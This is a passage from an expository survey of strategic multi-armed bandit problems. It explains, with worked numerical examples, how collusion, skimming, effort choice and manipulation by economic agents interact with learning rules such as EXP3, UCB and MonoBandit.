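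*Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) relaxes the second requirement. Its agents do not see the whole record, but each can exchange messages with a few neighbours in a network before each payment. Under EXP3, an agent's chance of getting the job depends on its own weight and the average weight of all the agents. Each agent starts from its own weight and repeatedly averages with its neighbours until its figure is close to that average. It can then calculate $p$ and pay $\theta(1-p)$ as before. An agent gains nothing from lying to its neighbours if the lie leaves the division of jobs unchanged, and a lie that shifts the division far enough sets off the threat. The principal's total is again at most of order $\sqrt{KT\delta}$.

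Ben Yahmed and colleagues simulated ten such agents over 500,000 rounds. Seven had a mean reward of 0.4, and the others had 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The principal used a version of EXP3 and hired all ten about equally often. She received 105,169 in total, or 0.21 per round, whereas the best agent alone could have passed on about 450,000. The agents' payments thus took away most of her return, but 0.21 is still well above zero. By the formula for $\theta$, a hundred times as many rounds would lower her return per round to about 0.07.

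The simulation does not test whether the agents would stick to the arrangement. The strategy lets an agent fall $7\sqrt{KT\delta}$ jobs behind before retaliating, about 825,000 here, but an equal share was only 50,000 jobs, so no agent could have triggered the retaliation. With ten agents, triggering it would require a run of at least about 60 billion rounds.

Agents who simply learn from their own experience may well compete. *A bandit model of bilateral trade with two-sided learning*, a set of seminar slides by Watt and Aybas (2021), studies a buyer who chooses among sellers after seeing their prices. When three simulated sellers each learned to set prices independently, the buyer did quite well, because the seller with the most valuable good lowered its price to sell more often. Watt and Aybas also describe a joint strategy in which each seller raises its price when it sells more than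 its share, all sellers cut prices when the buyer stops buying, and anyone who deviates faces a permanent price war. They argue that sellers who follow this strategy take almost all the gains. This suggests that collusion depends on agents coordinating on a strategy, although the evidence for the competitive outcome is a single simulated example.

Switching from EXP3 to another rule with the same kind of guarantee does not help the principal, because the theorem covers all such rules. In other settings the choice of rule does matter. Schneider (2018), in *Learning Algorithms in Strategic Environments*, studied a buyer who learns how to bid in repeated auctions. If the buyer uses a rule that almost always picks one of the bids with the best record, as EXP3 does, the seller can design the auction to take the buyer's entire gain. If the buyer uses a different low-regret rule, the seller can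 earn no more than the best one-off sale would bring.

### Making the best agent pay the second-best mean

Braverman and colleagues also found a rule that restores the competitive outcome. It works like a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It assumes that each agent knows its own mean.

1. The principal hires each agent once. She treats the amount that agent $i$ passes on, $w_i$, as a report of its mean.
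2. The agent with the highest report wins. Let $w'$ be the second-highest report.
3. She hires the winner for almost all the remaining rounds and asks for exactly $w'$ each time. If the winner ever fails to pay it, she stops hiring that agent. If the winner always pays, it gets one extra round in which it may keep everything.
4. At the end, she hires each agent for a further $u + \log w_i$ rounds on average, where $u$ is a number large enough to keep this positive. The agents may keep everything they receive in these rounds.

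The fourth step rewards the agents for reporting honestly in the first. An agent with mean $\mu$ who reports $w$ loses $w$ at the start and gains $\mu(u + \log w)$ at the end. The derivative of its total with respect to $w$ is $\mu/w - 1$, which is positive when $w$ is below $\mu$ and negative when it is above, so the agent does best by reporting $w = \mu$. This kind of payment is called a *logarithmic scoring rule*. For example, if $u$ is 3 and B's mean is 0.8, B gets 1.42 if it reports 0.8, 1.40 if it reports 1, and 1.27 if it reports 0.4.

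The agents have no reason to lie in the third step either, because the winner's price depends only on what others reported. If B reports more than 1 to beat A, it has to pay 1 for jobs that bring it 0.8. If A reports less than 0.8, it loses jobs on which it would have kept 0.2. Honest reporting is therefore a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for each agent whatever the others do. The principal receives the second-best mean, 0.8, in all but a few rounds, and A keeps 0.2.

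This works only if she can commit to it in advance. By the last step, she already has nearly all the money she will get, and she gains nothing by hiring agents who will keep the whole return. If the agents expect her to skip that step, they have no reason to report honestly in the first one.

B also has very little incentive to report truthfully, since it loses only about 0.15 over the whole game by reporting 0.4 instead of 0.8. Yet that false report halves what the principal collects from A in every round. Agents who ignore tiny losses might therefore settle on a false report. The version of the paper that Braverman and colleagues published in 2019 has a stronger result, a rule that brings the principal the second-best mean in every approximate equilibrium, as long as the amount any agent could gain by deviating grows more slowly than $T$. Under such a rule, B must lose far more than a fraction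 of one round's reward by reporting falsely.

### Why she cannot be sure of more

A earns 1 and passes on 0.8, and the principal may want some of the 0.2 that A keeps. Braverman and colleagues proved that no rule that gives agents a dominant strategy can guarantee her the second-best mean plus any fixed fraction of the gap between the best and second-best means.

A strong agent can limit the principal's share by imitating a weaker agent and keeping the difference. Suppose B earns nothing, so the second-best mean is zero, and A earns 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 per job. Only A knows the amount. The principal wants a rule that brings her at least half of A's reward per round, whichever amount A earns.

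| A's reward per job | Least that A must keep per round | Principal's target per round | Share of rounds A must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 125% |

In the first row, A must get at least half the rounds to cover the principal's target. If A's reward is 0.25, it can pretend to earn 0.125, get half the rounds, and keep the extra 0.125 in each, which averages 0.0625 per round overall. A will behave honestly only if that earns it at least as much. Its jobs must then produce 0.0625 per round for A and 0.125 for the principal, which takes 75% of the rounds. The same calculation gives the other rows. An agent who earns 1 would have to work in 125% of the rounds, so no rule can both meet the principal's target and keep that agent honest.

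The same contradiction appears for a smaller fraction when A's possible rewards cover a wider range. This is a worst-case result for a principal who knows nothing about A's reward. If she knows that A earns at least 0.9 per job, she can demand 0.9 per job and threaten never to hire A again if it returns less.

### Honest agents and the outside option

Some agents may pass on everything they receive, whatever the rule. Braverman and colleagues adapted their rule to a mixture of these honest agents and self-interested ones, where the principal does not know which agents are honest. An honest agent passes on its actual reward, which varies by chance, and does not state its mean reward. The principal therefore has to hire each agent many times and average what it passes on.

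Apart from a vanishing shortfall, the principal's guaranteed return per round is the larger of the best mean among the honest agents and the second-best mean among the self-interested ones. If two self-interested agents have means of 1 and 0.7, and an honest one has 0.9, she receives 0.9, because the strongest agent has to match the honest one to win. If the agent with mean 1 is the honest one instead, she receives 1.

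An outside option with a known payoff works like an honest agent with a known mean. If it pays 0.3, the principal can include it among the choices of a low-regret rule, and her total will be at least $0.3T - \delta$ even if all the agents collude. In the auction, she can ask the winner for 0.3 or the second-best report, whichever is higher. If the outside option pays zero, as usual, it gives her no protection in this model, since an agent who passes on nothing also leaves her with zero.

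In Watt and Aybas's version, the buyer can decline to buy, which stops sellers from charging more than the good is worth but otherwise helps the buyer little. In one simulation with a single seller and a good worth 1.4 on average, the seller settled mostly on a price of 1.3. The buyer accepted that price 99.7% of the time and gained only 0.1 per purchase.

### Agents who cannot pass on more than they receive

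Both the collusive payments and the auction assume that an agent can pay from its own funds. An agent who succeeds half the time cannot hand over its mean of 0.5 after a failure unless it has money of its own. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies agents who can never pass on more than the reward they have just received. Its example is an online shop that pays for referrals and can hide a sale from the advertiser who sent the customer, but cannot invent one.

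Under this restriction, the principal has to estimate each agent's mean from many rounds of payments. In a trial of fixed length, an agent knows it will get its $N$ rounds whatever it does. It could keep all its returns during the trial, so the reward for honesty has to grow in proportion to $N$. Errors in the estimates also affect the price the winner pays in every later round. Balancing the two losses gives a shortfall of order $T^{2/3}$, as with explore-then-commit.

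Ben Yahmed and colleagues reduce the shortfall with *strategic successive elimination*, which bases the length of each agent's trial on how much of the return it passes on.

1. The principal hires the remaining agents in turn and keeps an average of what each passes on.
2. After each full turn, she drops any agent who is clearly behind the leader. "Clearly" means that the agent's average plus a margin of error is no higher than the leader's average minus the same margin. The margin is the one that UCB uses, $\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$ after $n$ rounds each.
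3. When one agent is left, she hires it for the rest of the game. If its later average falls below the runner-up's and also clearly below its own earlier average, she stops hiring it, and it loses its bonus.
4. At the end, she pays bonuses in money. The winner gets the difference between its own average and the runner-up's for each round it worked. Each agent she dropped gets $16 \log T$ divided by the gap between its average and the leader's. Each agent also gets back the last amount it passed on before its trial ended.

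An agent who keeps part of its return appears to perform worse, so the principal drops it sooner and pays it a smaller bonus. Suppose the game has a million rounds, agent A's mean return is 1 and agent B's is 0.8. If B is honest, the gap is 0.2, and B stays for about 2,760 rounds and earns a bonus of about 1,105. If B keeps 0.2 per round, the gap the principal sees doubles to 0.4. B then stays for only about 690 rounds, keeps 138 and gets a bonus of 553, for a total of 691. B also cannot stay longer by overstating its return, since it can pass on no more than it receives.

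Each unit of return the winner keeps reduces its bonus by one unit, so it gains nothing by skimming. If it skims too much, it loses the job and the whole bonus. Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved that honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent at every point in the game, whatever has happened so far.

The principal still ends up with the second-best mean per round, even though the agents pass on everything. A passes on 1 per round, but she pays 0.2 of that back to A as a bonus. She could do better if agents cared only about how often they got work and not about how much they kept. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Feng, Parkes and Xu that ordinary bandit rules would then bring her close to the best mean.

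If bonuses count as a cost and the benchmark is the second-best mean, the principal's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$. For two agents and a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 5,300, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$, and the difference widens as $T$ grows. If the gaps between the agents are large, regret is only of order $\log T$ divided by the gaps. The relevant gaps are those between the best agent and the others, as in an ordinary bandit problem, and those between the second-best agent and the agents below it, because the second-best mean sets the winner's price.

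Only the top two agents need to be honest for this to work. In a simulation with six agents and 10,000 rounds, regret was lowest when the four weakest agents gave the principal nothing, because the principal dropped them sooner. It was somewhat higher when everyone was honest, and highest when all six kept arbitrary fractions of their rewards. The agents also earned more by being honest than by keeping arbitrary fractions. The simulated agents followed fixed strategies, so the experiment does not show how agents would behave if they searched for the best strategy.

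Ben Yahmed and colleagues doubt that a bonus could make UCB work the same way. Earlier research on a similar problem found that rules that make honesty optimal must separate exploration from exploitation, whereas UCB combines the two in every choice.

Neither the auction nor the elimination rule accounts for payments between agents. In the example with a million rounds, B would earn only about 310 if it passed on nothing, roughly 800 less than it earns by being honest. But A's bonus would rise from 0.2 to 1 per round, a gain of about 800,000, and the principal would be left with almost nothing. If A paid B 1,000 to do this, both would be better off than if B were honest.

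## Online workers who choose their effort

Someone doing small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk can rush a task, do it normally or take extra care. If the fee is the same each time, the platform can reward care only by sending the worker more tasks. In *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023) ask whether this is enough to get the best possible work.

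### The worker's choice

The platform is the principal and the workers are the agents. When the platform picks worker $i$, the task starts with a quality between 0 and 1, drawn at random with mean $\mu_i$. The worker sees this quality and then changes it by adding effort, which can be negative. Negative effort lowers the quality and saves the worker trouble. The platform sees only the final quality, which is its return. Worker $i$ can deliver a quality of at most $M_i$.

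Over $T$ rounds, the worker's utility is

$$u_i = \mathbb{E}[N_i] - \mathbb{E}[C_i],$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times the platform picks the worker and $C_i$ is the total effort. Each pick is worth 1. For a worker with a natural mean of 0.6 and a ceiling of 1, a job is worth 1 with no effort, 0.6 on average at full effort, and 1.6 if the worker lets the quality drop to zero.

The platform aims to receive $M_{\text{top}}$, the highest ceiling of any worker, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This target is higher than the benchmark in an ordinary bandit problem, which would be the best natural mean.

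Workers know their own mean and ceiling and remember their own jobs. They don't see which other workers the platform picks, what others deliver or how many rounds have passed. Esmaeili and colleagues call this *blind observation*.

No rule that has low regret when agents' quality is fixed can make full effort a dominant strategy. Suppose workers A and B have mean returns of 0.6 and 0.5 without effort, and each can reach 1 with full effort. If B makes no effort, A can also make none and still get nearly all the jobs, earning about 1 per round. With full effort, A would earn only 0.6. The platform therefore needs at least two workers with the highest ceiling, so that each has a rival to keep up with.

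### Three properties of a selection rule

Esmaeili and colleagues identify three properties of a selection algorithm that together make it an equilibrium for all the top workers to give full effort. They prove that UCB, which adds a margin of error to each average, and epsilon-greedy, which sometimes picks at random, both have all three properties.

**Sharp adaptivity** prevents workers from doing good work early and then relying on that record to keep getting chosen. Call a worker honest if they never choose to make their work worse, and let $\mu_H$ be the highest natural mean among honest workers. Under a sharply adaptive rule, anyone who gets a fixed share of the rounds must deliver at least about $\mu_H$ on average over those rounds. Explore-then-commit lacks this property, because a worker could deliver 1 throughout the trial, be chosen for the remaining rounds, and then deliver 0.

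UCB has this property for the same reason that it soon stops hiring inferior agents of fixed quality. It almost never picks a worker whose average is more than twice the margin of error below $\mu_H$. For a worker hired 500,000 times in a game of a million rounds, that allows an average shortfall of about 0.015 per job. Epsilon-greedy also has the property, because its random picks keep its estimate of the honest worker accurate.

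**Monotonicity** means that if a worker switches to full effort on every job, no other worker gets more jobs, given the same random outcomes. Under UCB, the switch raises that worker's score and doesn't change the others' scores. The platform then assigns jobs to the other workers in the same order as before, but fewer in total.

**Fairness among the top workers** means that workers who always deliver the highest return get almost the same number of jobs, so each can count on a share worth working for. Under UCB, these workers have equal averages, so the margin of error decides which of them is chosen. The margin is larger for those who have had fewer jobs, so their job counts never differ by more than one. Epsilon-greedy instead breaks ties at random.

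### Why slackening does not pay

Suppose A and B both have a natural mean of 0.6 and a ceiling of 1, and the platform uses UCB for a million rounds. B always delivers 1. The table shows what happens if A delivers a constant return on every job.

| A's return | Jobs A gets | A's gain per job | A's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0.600 | 300,000 |
| 0.999 | 433,500 | 0.601 | 260,500 |
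| 0.99 | 113,800 | 0.610 | 69,400 |
| 0.9 | 2,500 | 0.700 | 1,750 |
| 0.6 (no effort) | 170 | 1.000 | 170 |

A saves about 430 units of effort in total by delivering 0.999, but loses 66,500 jobs, each worth 0.6. The loss is so large because the two workers' margins of error are tiny after hundreds of thousands of jobs, so even a small difference in their averages determines who gets the work.

Slacking on only some jobs doesn't help A much either. By monotonicity and fairness, A can't get more than about half the jobs. While still getting half, A can save at most about 3,700 units of effort over the whole game, which is roughly 1% of A's total gain. That share shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so full effort is an approximate equilibrium, whatever the workers with lower ceilings do.

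There could still be other equilibria in which the platform gets less. Esmaeili and colleagues rule these out if, for every top worker $i$, there are more than $2/(1 + \mu_i - M_{\text{top}})$ top workers. With natural means of 0.6 and a ceiling of 1, four top workers are enough. Suppose the platform receives less than 1 in some share of the rounds. At least one of the four gets no more than a quarter of those jobs. Each job is worth at most 1.6 to the worker, so that worker earns at most 0.4 per round on average over those rounds. By switching to full effort, that worker would win all of those jobs and earn 0.6 per round.

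The equilibrium also requires that full effort be worth more to a worker than not working. Suppose a unit of effort costs 3, returns come in steps of 0.2, and two workers have a natural return of 0.5. Both can deliver 0.8 at a small profit, and only A can deliver 1, at a loss of 0.5. Under epsilon-greedy, A can deliver 1 on the first job and 0.8 on every later one. A's average then stays above 0.8, and A gets almost all the jobs instead of half.

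### When workers do not play the equilibrium

Real workers make mistakes and do not always optimise. With a sharply adaptive rule, the platform still receives at least about $\mu_H$ per round, whatever the other workers do and whatever effort costs them. If the best honest worker naturally delivers 0.6, the platform gets at least about 0.6 per round even if the others behave erratically. This guarantee is the only part of the result that requires an honest worker.

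Rules that work well in equilibrium can lack this protection. Esmaeili and colleagues consider a version of Braverman and colleagues' auction in which the platform rotates jobs among the top bidders and permanently drops anyone who delivers less than the agreed level. Suppose ten equally good workers always try to deliver that level, but each has a 1% chance of falling short on any job. Each lasts 100 jobs on average, so the platform runs out of workers after about 1,000 of its million rounds. UCB would barely react to an occasional slip, because it relies on workers' averages.

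### Finding the top level when nobody knows it

The equilibrium described so far assumes that everyone knows the top level, as Uber drivers know that five stars is the most they can get. If nobody knows it, the platform can add an auction before it starts using UCB.

1. Each worker does one job, and its quality counts as a report of their ceiling.
2. The platform announces the second-highest report, $m'$.
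3. It discards these first returns and runs UCB. It permanently blocks any worker who reported $m'$ or less but later delivers more than $m'$.
4. At the end, it gives each worker a small number of jobs in proportion to their average return under UCB. Workers can slack off in these jobs, which gives weaker workers a reason to do their best earlier.

If two workers share the top ceiling, $m'$ equals that ceiling and the platform receives that amount. If only one worker has the top ceiling, that worker delivers slightly more than $m'$ and gets nearly all the jobs, so the platform receives only about the second-highest ceiling.

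The blocking rule stops the strongest worker from pretending to be weak. Suppose three workers each have a natural mean of 0.1, and their ceilings are 1, 0.8 and 0.3. If the strongest reports honestly, $m'$ is 0.8 and they keep about 0.3 per job. If they report 0.1 instead, $m'$ falls to 0.3 and the second worker delivers only slightly more than 0.3. Without the blocking rule, the strongest could deliver 0.4, win nearly every job and keep 0.7 per job.

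### Blind observation and collusion

Collusion among agents who skim depends on noticing when one of them takes more than its share. Workers cannot notice this under blind observation, because someone who has done 400 jobs does not know whether 800 or 8,000 rounds have passed. They can base what they deliver on their 400th job only on their first 399. So if a rival switches to full effort, the other workers may get fewer jobs, but they will do those jobs the same way.

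Esmaeili and colleagues name Mechanical Turk and Uber as platforms where workers don't see whom the platform selects, but they offer no evidence on how much workers find out in practice. Many online marketplaces publish each seller's average rating and number of reviews, which show roughly who is getting the work and how well they do it. Workers can also talk to one another. Exchanging messages was enough for the skimming agents of Ben Yahmed and colleagues to collude, although those agents shared a clock, which blind workers don't have.

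Public ratings would not affect the fallback guarantee, since it holds however workers behave. Full effort would still be an equilibrium, because a worker gains nothing from watching rivals who never react. But the proof that no worse equilibrium exists would fail, since it assumes that workers can't respond to each other.

Whether collusion would return may depend on the platform's rule. Suppose A and B have each done 50,000 jobs at 0.6 without effort, and A starts delivering 0.7. Under UCB with a million rounds, A's average rises faster than A's margin of error shrinks, so the platform picks A in every remaining round. B can see this in the public ratings but never gets another job in which to retaliate. But under EXP3, the platform would have to give B work again if B would deliver more than A for long enough, so B's threat to retaliate would still work.

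### Impatient workers and slow learning

The workers in this model value a job in the last round as much as one in the first, and they spend effort only after the platform has picked them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues instead study video producers who discount the future and put effort into a new video every round, whether or not the platform recommends it. When the platform uses variants of EXP3 or multiplicative weights, the producers' effort falls towards zero over time.

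This happens because these rules learn more and more slowly. A good video today raises the producer's chance of being recommended later by an amount proportional to the learning rate, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. Suppose a recommendation is worth 1, a video of quality $q$ costs $q^2$, and producers value each round at 90% of the one before. With full feedback, quality in round $t$ is at most about $9/\sqrt{t}$, which is 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round one million.

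Hu and colleagues show that the platform can prevent this decline by punishing producers for low-quality work. With $P$ producers and the same costs, effort then stays on the order of $1/\sqrt{P}$. At that level, the cost of making a video is about equal to the value of an equal share of the recommendations.

### Inflating returns on a limited budget

Extra effort in these models makes the work better, whereas a restaurant that hands out free desserts to get better reviews raises its rating without improving its cooking. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies agents who want to be picked as often as possible and can inflate their returns, each within a fixed total budget.

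The platform's loss is roughly limited to the size of the budgets. Suppose the best restaurant has a true average of 0.7, and a weaker one has a true average of 0.5 and a budget of 100. To look as good as the best, the weaker restaurant has to add 0.2 per visit, so its budget lasts for 500 visits. The platform loses 0.2 on each visit, or 100 in total. With the same budget, a restaurant with a true average of 0.69 could keep up for 10,000 visits, but the platform would lose only 0.01 on each, again 100 in total.

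Feng and colleagues proved that, under UCB, the loss from each inferior agent is at most about the larger of three times its budget and the usual amount of order $\log T$. This holds however the agent times its spending. They obtained similar bounds for epsilon-greedy and for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each agent at random and picks the highest. If the budgets grow more slowly than $T$, the platform still picks the best agent in almost every round.

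Under UCB, an agent's dominant strategy is to spend its whole budget on its first pick, even though later returns dilute the early boost and every extra pick narrows the agent's margin of error. Where ratings have a maximum, such as five stars, the agent raises every rating to the maximum until the budget runs out. In simulations with three agents over 10,000 rounds, regret grew roughly in line with the total budget, and Thompson sampling did best. Giving the best agent a budget as well made little difference.

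These bounds assume that nobody can lower the best agent's returns. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker who can do so, for example by posting fake bad reviews of a rival, needs a budget of only order $\log T$ to cause losses proportional to $T$.

The factor of three is too loose for the effort problem. If a worker's natural mean is 0.3 below the best honest worker's, the bound doesn't rule out that they could keep a fixed share of the jobs by adding only 0.1 per job. Esmaeili and colleagues therefore needed a new proof that the worker must make up the full 0.3.

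### Quality chosen once

Someone who posts a video or answers a question online puts in the effort once, before anyone sees the result. *Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Ghosh, 2013) presents a model of this case by Ghosh and Patrick Hummel. Up to $K$ people decide whether to contribute and at what quality. The site then shows each of $T$ viewers one contribution, and the viewer votes on it. A contributor's utility is the number of views their contribution gets minus the cost of producing it at the chosen quality.

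With UCB, the outcome depends on the number of viewers per contributor. If $T$ grows faster than $K \log T$, everyone contributes, and quality approaches the maximum in every symmetric equilibrium. If the number of viewers per contributor stays bounded, UCB uses much of its audience to show each contribution once. Too few viewers are then left to compete for, so contributors keep their quality below a fixed limit.

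Ghosh describes a remedy that runs UCB on a random selection of at most $\sqrt{T}$ contributions and never shows the rest. With a million viewers and 500,000 contributors, the site would select 1,000 contributions. Each contributor then has only a 1 in 500 chance of getting any views, but a selected contribution that stands out can get a large share of the million views. Under this rule, average quality approaches the maximum for any number of contributors up to $T$.

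## An endowment choosing among fund managers

In the model of Esmaeili and colleagues, the platform can reward a good worker only with more work. In the running example of Collina and colleagues' paper, an endowment hires fund managers and can also pay them by results. In each round, it hires one of $k$ managers or buys an index fund. It offers the same contract throughout, so it only has to decide whom to hire.

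Collina and colleagues compare the endowment's earnings with what it would have earned by hiring the best manager permanently. They prove that the endowment does about as well or better, as long as its selection rule rewards good returns and the managers do not react to one another.

### Effort, states and beliefs

The hired manager chooses an effort $a$ between 0 and 1. His cost $c_i(a)$ is convex, which means that each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the last. The probability of each outcome changes linearly with effort. If a manager beats the index with probability 0.4 at zero effort and 0.8 at full effort, he does so with probability 0.6 at half effort.

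The probabilities also depend on the *state of the world* in that round, such as a credit crunch or a boom in technology shares. The managers cannot influence the state, and the same state can help one manager and hurt another. States can come in any order, with no pattern or fixed frequency.

Managers plan over all $T$ rounds, so they need beliefs about future states. These beliefs may be wrong and may differ between managers. After two good years, one manager may expect a third while another expects a crash. Collina and colleagues assume that every manager knows the others' beliefs and costs, and that nobody considers any sequence of states impossible.

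The contract $v$ pays the manager $v(r)$ for a return of $r$, and the endowment keeps $r - v(r)$. The contract has to be concave, so each further unit of return adds no more to the manager's pay than the one before. A fixed fee plus a share of the return is concave, but a bonus that starts only above a target is not.

The endowment knows much less than the managers do.

| | The endowment | The managers |
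|---|---|---|
| Whom it hired in past rounds | sees | see |
| Past returns | sees | see |
| Past effort | does not see | see |
| Past states of the world | does not see | see |

Fund managers in this model know the endowment's selection rule, and if the endowment uses random draws to choose, it publishes each draw after the round. The managers therefore have all the information they would need to collude, whereas the workers in Esmaeili and colleagues' paper see only their own jobs and so cannot coordinate.

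### An equilibrium without threats

Collina and colleagues consider only *non-responsive* strategies, in which a manager's effort depends only on past states and past random draws. Without this restriction, managers could threaten one another and sustain almost any behaviour in equilibrium. Under it, a manager may work less after a crash, but not in response to a rival's effort or to whom the endowment hired, since hiring depends on his rivals' returns.

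They prove that every selection rule has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

1. **Restrict the strategies.** Suppose managers can use only non-responsive strategies. A strategy is then a list of effort levels, one for each possible history of states and draws. The model has finitely many of these histories.
2. **Find an equilibrium with random effort.** Small changes in effort change the expected payoffs only slightly. A theorem that Glicksberg proved in 1951 then guarantees an equilibrium, but the managers may have to choose their effort at random.
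3. **Replace random effort by its average.** Suppose a manager works at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. If he always works at 0.5 instead, the probability of every return stays the same, because probabilities change in a straight line with effort. The endowment's later choices and the other managers' prospects therefore stay the same too. His own cost cannot rise, because it is convex. If effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$, his average cost falls from 0.17 to 0.125.
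4. **Return to the full game.** Now let managers react to each other again. Since nobody chooses at random, each manager can already work out from the states and draws whom the endowment hired and how hard he worked. Watching the others tells him nothing new, so he cannot gain by reacting to them while they do not react to him.

The third step does not depend on the shape of the contract, concave or not, because a manager's expected pay is an average over outcomes and so also changes linearly with effort.

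### Why competition only raises effort

A manager with a permanent post has no reason to look beyond the current round. Given his beliefs about the state, he chooses the effort that maximises his expected pay minus his cost in that round. This effort, or the lowest such effort if there are several, is his *one-round optimum*. The contract from the opening example pays 0.1 plus 30% of the return. If effort $a$ returns $a$ at a cost of $a^2/2$, the manager's one-round optimum under this contract is 0.3. He gains 0.145 per round, and the endowment keeps 0.11.

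Under a *monotone* rule, a higher return never lowers a manager's chance of later work. In a non-responsive equilibrium under such a rule, no manager works less than would be best for him in a single round.

Suppose a manager plans to work below his one-round optimum after some history. If he instead raises his effort to the optimum in that round and changes nothing else, his payoff in that round rises by definition. His expected return also rises, so his chances of later work are at least as good as before. The other managers don't respond, because their strategies ignore what he does. He is better off overall, so his original plan was not part of an equilibrium.

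The assumption about beliefs matters here. If the manager thought the history could never happen, he would see no gain in changing his plan for it and might leave a poor plan in place.

Under this argument, a manager may still work harder than his one-round optimum. At an effort of 0.4, the manager in the example gains 0.14 today instead of 0.145. If the higher return brings him an average of 0.04 more jobs, he makes up the loss.

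The argument works only if future jobs are worth having. Suppose the contract pays a manager 10% of the return and no fixed fee, and he expects to return −0.5 next year however hard he works. He expects to owe the endowment 0.05 if he gets the job, so he may prefer to do badly this year to avoid being hired. A large enough fixed fee, or the right to turn down a job, removes this problem.

Collina and colleagues define monotonicity by raising one return in the record and leaving the rest unchanged. In practice, a higher return can change whom the endowment hires next, and therefore the rest of the record.

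The greedy rule satisfies their definition because a higher return can only raise a manager's average. In one example, the endowment tries A in year 1 and B in year 2, and B returns 0.3. In year 3 any active manager would return −1. After that, A would return 0.2 a year and B 0.3.

- If A returns 0.2 in year 1, the endowment hires B for year 3. B's average falls to −0.35, and A gets every job from year 4 on.
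- If A returns 0.4 in year 1, the endowment hires A for year 3. A's average falls to −0.3, and A never works again.

A manager who sees the bad year coming would rather do slightly worse in year 1, so the argument needs a stronger property. If everyone's potential returns in the other rounds stay the same, including those of managers the endowment does not hire, raising a manager's return in one round must never lower his chances of being hired later. Collina and colleagues prove that their proposed rule has this property.

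### From external regret to policy regret

Suppose the endowment uses a monotone rule whose external regret is at most $R(T)$, whatever the returns do. Then, for every manager $i$,

$$\text{endowment's total} \;\ge\; \text{total from } i \text{ at his actual effort} - R(T) \;\ge\; \text{total from } i \text{ at his one-round optimum} - R(T).$$

The first inequality is the external regret bound. It relies on strategies being non-responsive, which means the effort $i$ would have made in each round doesn't depend on whom the endowment hired. The second inequality holds because $i$ works at least as hard as his one-round optimum. The endowment would have earned the total at that optimum by giving $i$ a permanent post, so its policy regret is also at most $R(T)$.

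Suppose the manager in the example exerts effort 0.4 under competition. The endowment would then keep 0.18 per round by always hiring him at that effort. If its external regret is 0.02 per round, it earns at least 0.16 per round, compared with 0.11 from a permanent appointment. Its policy regret is therefore at most −0.05 per round.

Managers' wrong beliefs do not weaken the guarantee, because they affect both sides of the comparison. A manager's beliefs depend only on past states, so one who wrongly expects a crash and puts in less effort would do the same in a permanent post.

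This is consistent with the proof by Arora and colleagues that no rule keeps policy regret low against every possible reaction, because the agents in that proof do not benefit from how they behave.

The model assumes that a manager's effort affects only that round's return, so it leaves out managers who do better work when their job is secure. With such managers, the endowment might earn more by hiring one permanently than by using any monotone rule.

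### When a higher return does not help the endowment

The second inequality compares what the endowment keeps, but the argument about effort shows only that expected returns are higher. Collina and colleagues' proof goes from higher expected returns to the endowment keeping more without stating a condition on the contract. This step is valid under a linear contract. If the manager gets a share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the endowment keeps $1-\alpha$ of the return, so it gains whenever the expected return rises.

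Other concave contracts can cause trouble if they are too steep. Suppose the contract pays 1.5 times the return, minus a charge of 0.25, and effort $a$ produces a return of $a$ at a cost of $1.875a^2$.

| Effort | Return | Manager's pay | Manager's gain after cost | Endowment keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (one-round optimum) | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |

If competition raises effort from 0.4 to 0.5, the endowment loses its entire profit, because it pays the manager 1.5 units for each extra unit of return. The contract's slope must be at most 1 to keep the endowment from losing money on extra returns.

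Because of this contract's slope, a selection rule that learns from what the endowment keeps would count a higher return against a manager. It would then hire good managers less often, so it would not be monotone.

A slope of at most 1 is still not enough when the contract is curved. Suppose the manager covers all losses and receives nothing from gains, so the endowment keeps the return when it is positive and gets zero otherwise. An idle manager returns 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0 but leaves the endowment with 0.25 on average. A diligent manager always returns 0.1, which is a higher average return but leaves the endowment with only 0.1.

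The inference is safe if the slope is at most 1 and more effort never lowers the chance that the return exceeds any given level. It is also safe for linear contracts with a share of at most 1, with or without a fixed fee. But linear contracts require managers to pay after a bad year, and avoiding this requires a rule with low swap regret.

### MonoBandit

The endowment needs a rule that is monotone and has low external regret even when the states follow no pattern. Multiplicative weights has both properties under full feedback, which means seeing every manager's return. It is monotone because a higher return raises a manager's weight relative to the others'. The endowment, however, sees only the return of the manager it hired, so Collina and colleagues built *MonoBandit*, which runs a full-feedback rule on occasional random trials.

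1. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the endowment makes the round a trial and hires one of the $k$ managers at random, each with equal probability.
2. After a trial, it credits that manager with $k/\varepsilon$ times his return and credits the others with zero.
3. Otherwise, it hires a manager using the probabilities that multiplicative weights currently gives. It does not use the return from this round for learning, and credits everyone with zero.
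4. It updates the weights with these credits.

Each manager gets a trial in a fraction $\varepsilon/k$ of the rounds, so his credits equal his returns on average. Managers learn whether a round was a trial only after it ends, so they cannot save their effort for trials.

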